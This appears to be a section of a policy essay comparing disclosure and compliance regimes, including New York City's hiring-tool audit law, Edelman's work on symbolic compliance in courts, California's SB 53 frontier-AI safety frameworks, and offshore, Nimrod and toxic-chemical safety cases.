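New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or employees. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences in outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The law sets no limit on these differences, so an employer can report a large one and keep using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and can be higher for later ones.

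For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer judges whether its tool does. An employer that decides it doesn't need an audit publishes nothing and doesn't explain its decision. Outsiders then cannot tell an employer with no such tool from one that interpreted the law narrowly or ignored it. The students may also have missed some documents, but a notice that trained searchers cannot find is of little use to applicants.

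Official enforcement did not fill the gap. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, probably because applicants rarely know what software has rejected them.

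The AI laws leave some similar decisions to developers, such as whether a change to a framework is "material" under SB 53 and so needs explaining. The EU Code handles its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models better, because a signatory must justify using the exemption and the AI Office at least knows the signatory has claimed it.

### How courts come to accept the forms

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying why companies can visibly comply with a law and change little, mainly in employment discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but contained little detail about what a fair employer had to do. Companies responded by writing equal opportunity policies, opening compliance offices and setting up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they became normal practice.

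Edelman called such measures "symbolic structures" because they signal respect for the law whether or not they reduce discrimination. A complaint procedure with an independent investigator can protect workers, but from outside it looks much the same as one that can protect the company because the investigator treats each complaint as a personality clash.

In the last step of Edelman's account, employers point to the structures in court and judges accept them as evidence of fair treatment without asking how well they work, so the companies help define the law that was supposed to govern them. She and four co-authors tested this in 2011 on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often over time. They were most likely to do so when the worker suing had little power, and when the case depended on features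 of the organization that judges could not observe directly.

Published opinions leave out the many disputes that settle, and some judges may have deferred because the procedures were good. Symbolic structures can also have real effects. In a 2006 study of 708 private workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, while making particular people responsible for the results did considerably more. The compliance office in Edelman's account may therefore make a difference if someone in it is responsible for results.

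SB 53 resembles the early part of this process because it turned developers' own safety frameworks into a legal duty. A judge deciding whether a statement about risk was reasonable will find a biological planning test hard to evaluate, but will easily understand that a committee met and outside experts took part. If courts come to treat the committee as proof of care, developers will have good reason to hold meetings but less incentive to listen to the biologists who attend. No court has yet ruled on a framework, so this has not happened.

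### Conditions present where conduct changed

The table compares the cases on three features that might explain their results. It separates the North Sea from the Nimrod because their safety cases had different reviewers.

| Duty | Did conduct change? | Expert reader | Standard of adequacy | Power to send the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' reasons, in court | Yes, substantially in about 40 percent of returned cases | Judges are not experts, but opponents can hire them | Yes, from earlier cases | Yes |
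| UK governance code | More compliance, but often poor explanations | Some large investors | Guidance from 2012 | No, but shareholders can vote or sell |
| Offshore safety cases | Probably, though the evidence is thin | Yes, the regulator | Yes | Yes |
| Nimrod safety case | No | Yes, but the adviser did not check properly | On paper | On paper |
| Toxic chemical plans | Yes, by about 30 percent for some six years | A certified planner in Massachusetts | For the plan's contents, not for how much to reduce | No power to order the reductions |
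| Hiring-tool audits | Little sign of it | An auditor, if the employer hires one | None for the result | No |

Courts and offshore regulators had a standard for judging a decision and the power to reject it, whereas New York's hiring law provides neither for an employer's results. The Nimrod case shows that such features have to exist in practice, because an adviser who signs without checking is no more use than having no adviser.

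Other results don't fit this pattern. The toxic chemical laws have the best statistical evidence of success, even though officials could not force a factory to make the reductions in its plan. These laws had two other advantages. Planning could save factories money, and a public database listed each factory's releases every year, so anyone could see whether a plan had led to reductions. OMB's review of economic analysis had all three features (expert readers, written guidelines and the power to return a rule), but researchers could not show that it made rules more cost-effective. In Britain, large investors had the expertise to question boilerplate explanations and the votes to punish companies for them, but many apparently did not think it worth the effort.

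Reviewers' expertise also explains less than one might expect. Appeals court judges usually know little about car crashes or air pollution, while QinetiQ knew a lot about aircraft. But the judges had help from an opponent, State Farm, an insurer that would pay for injuries and so had a financial reason to look for the explanation that NHTSA had left out. Nobody at the Nimrod meetings stood to gain by pointing out that 40 percent of the hazards were still open.
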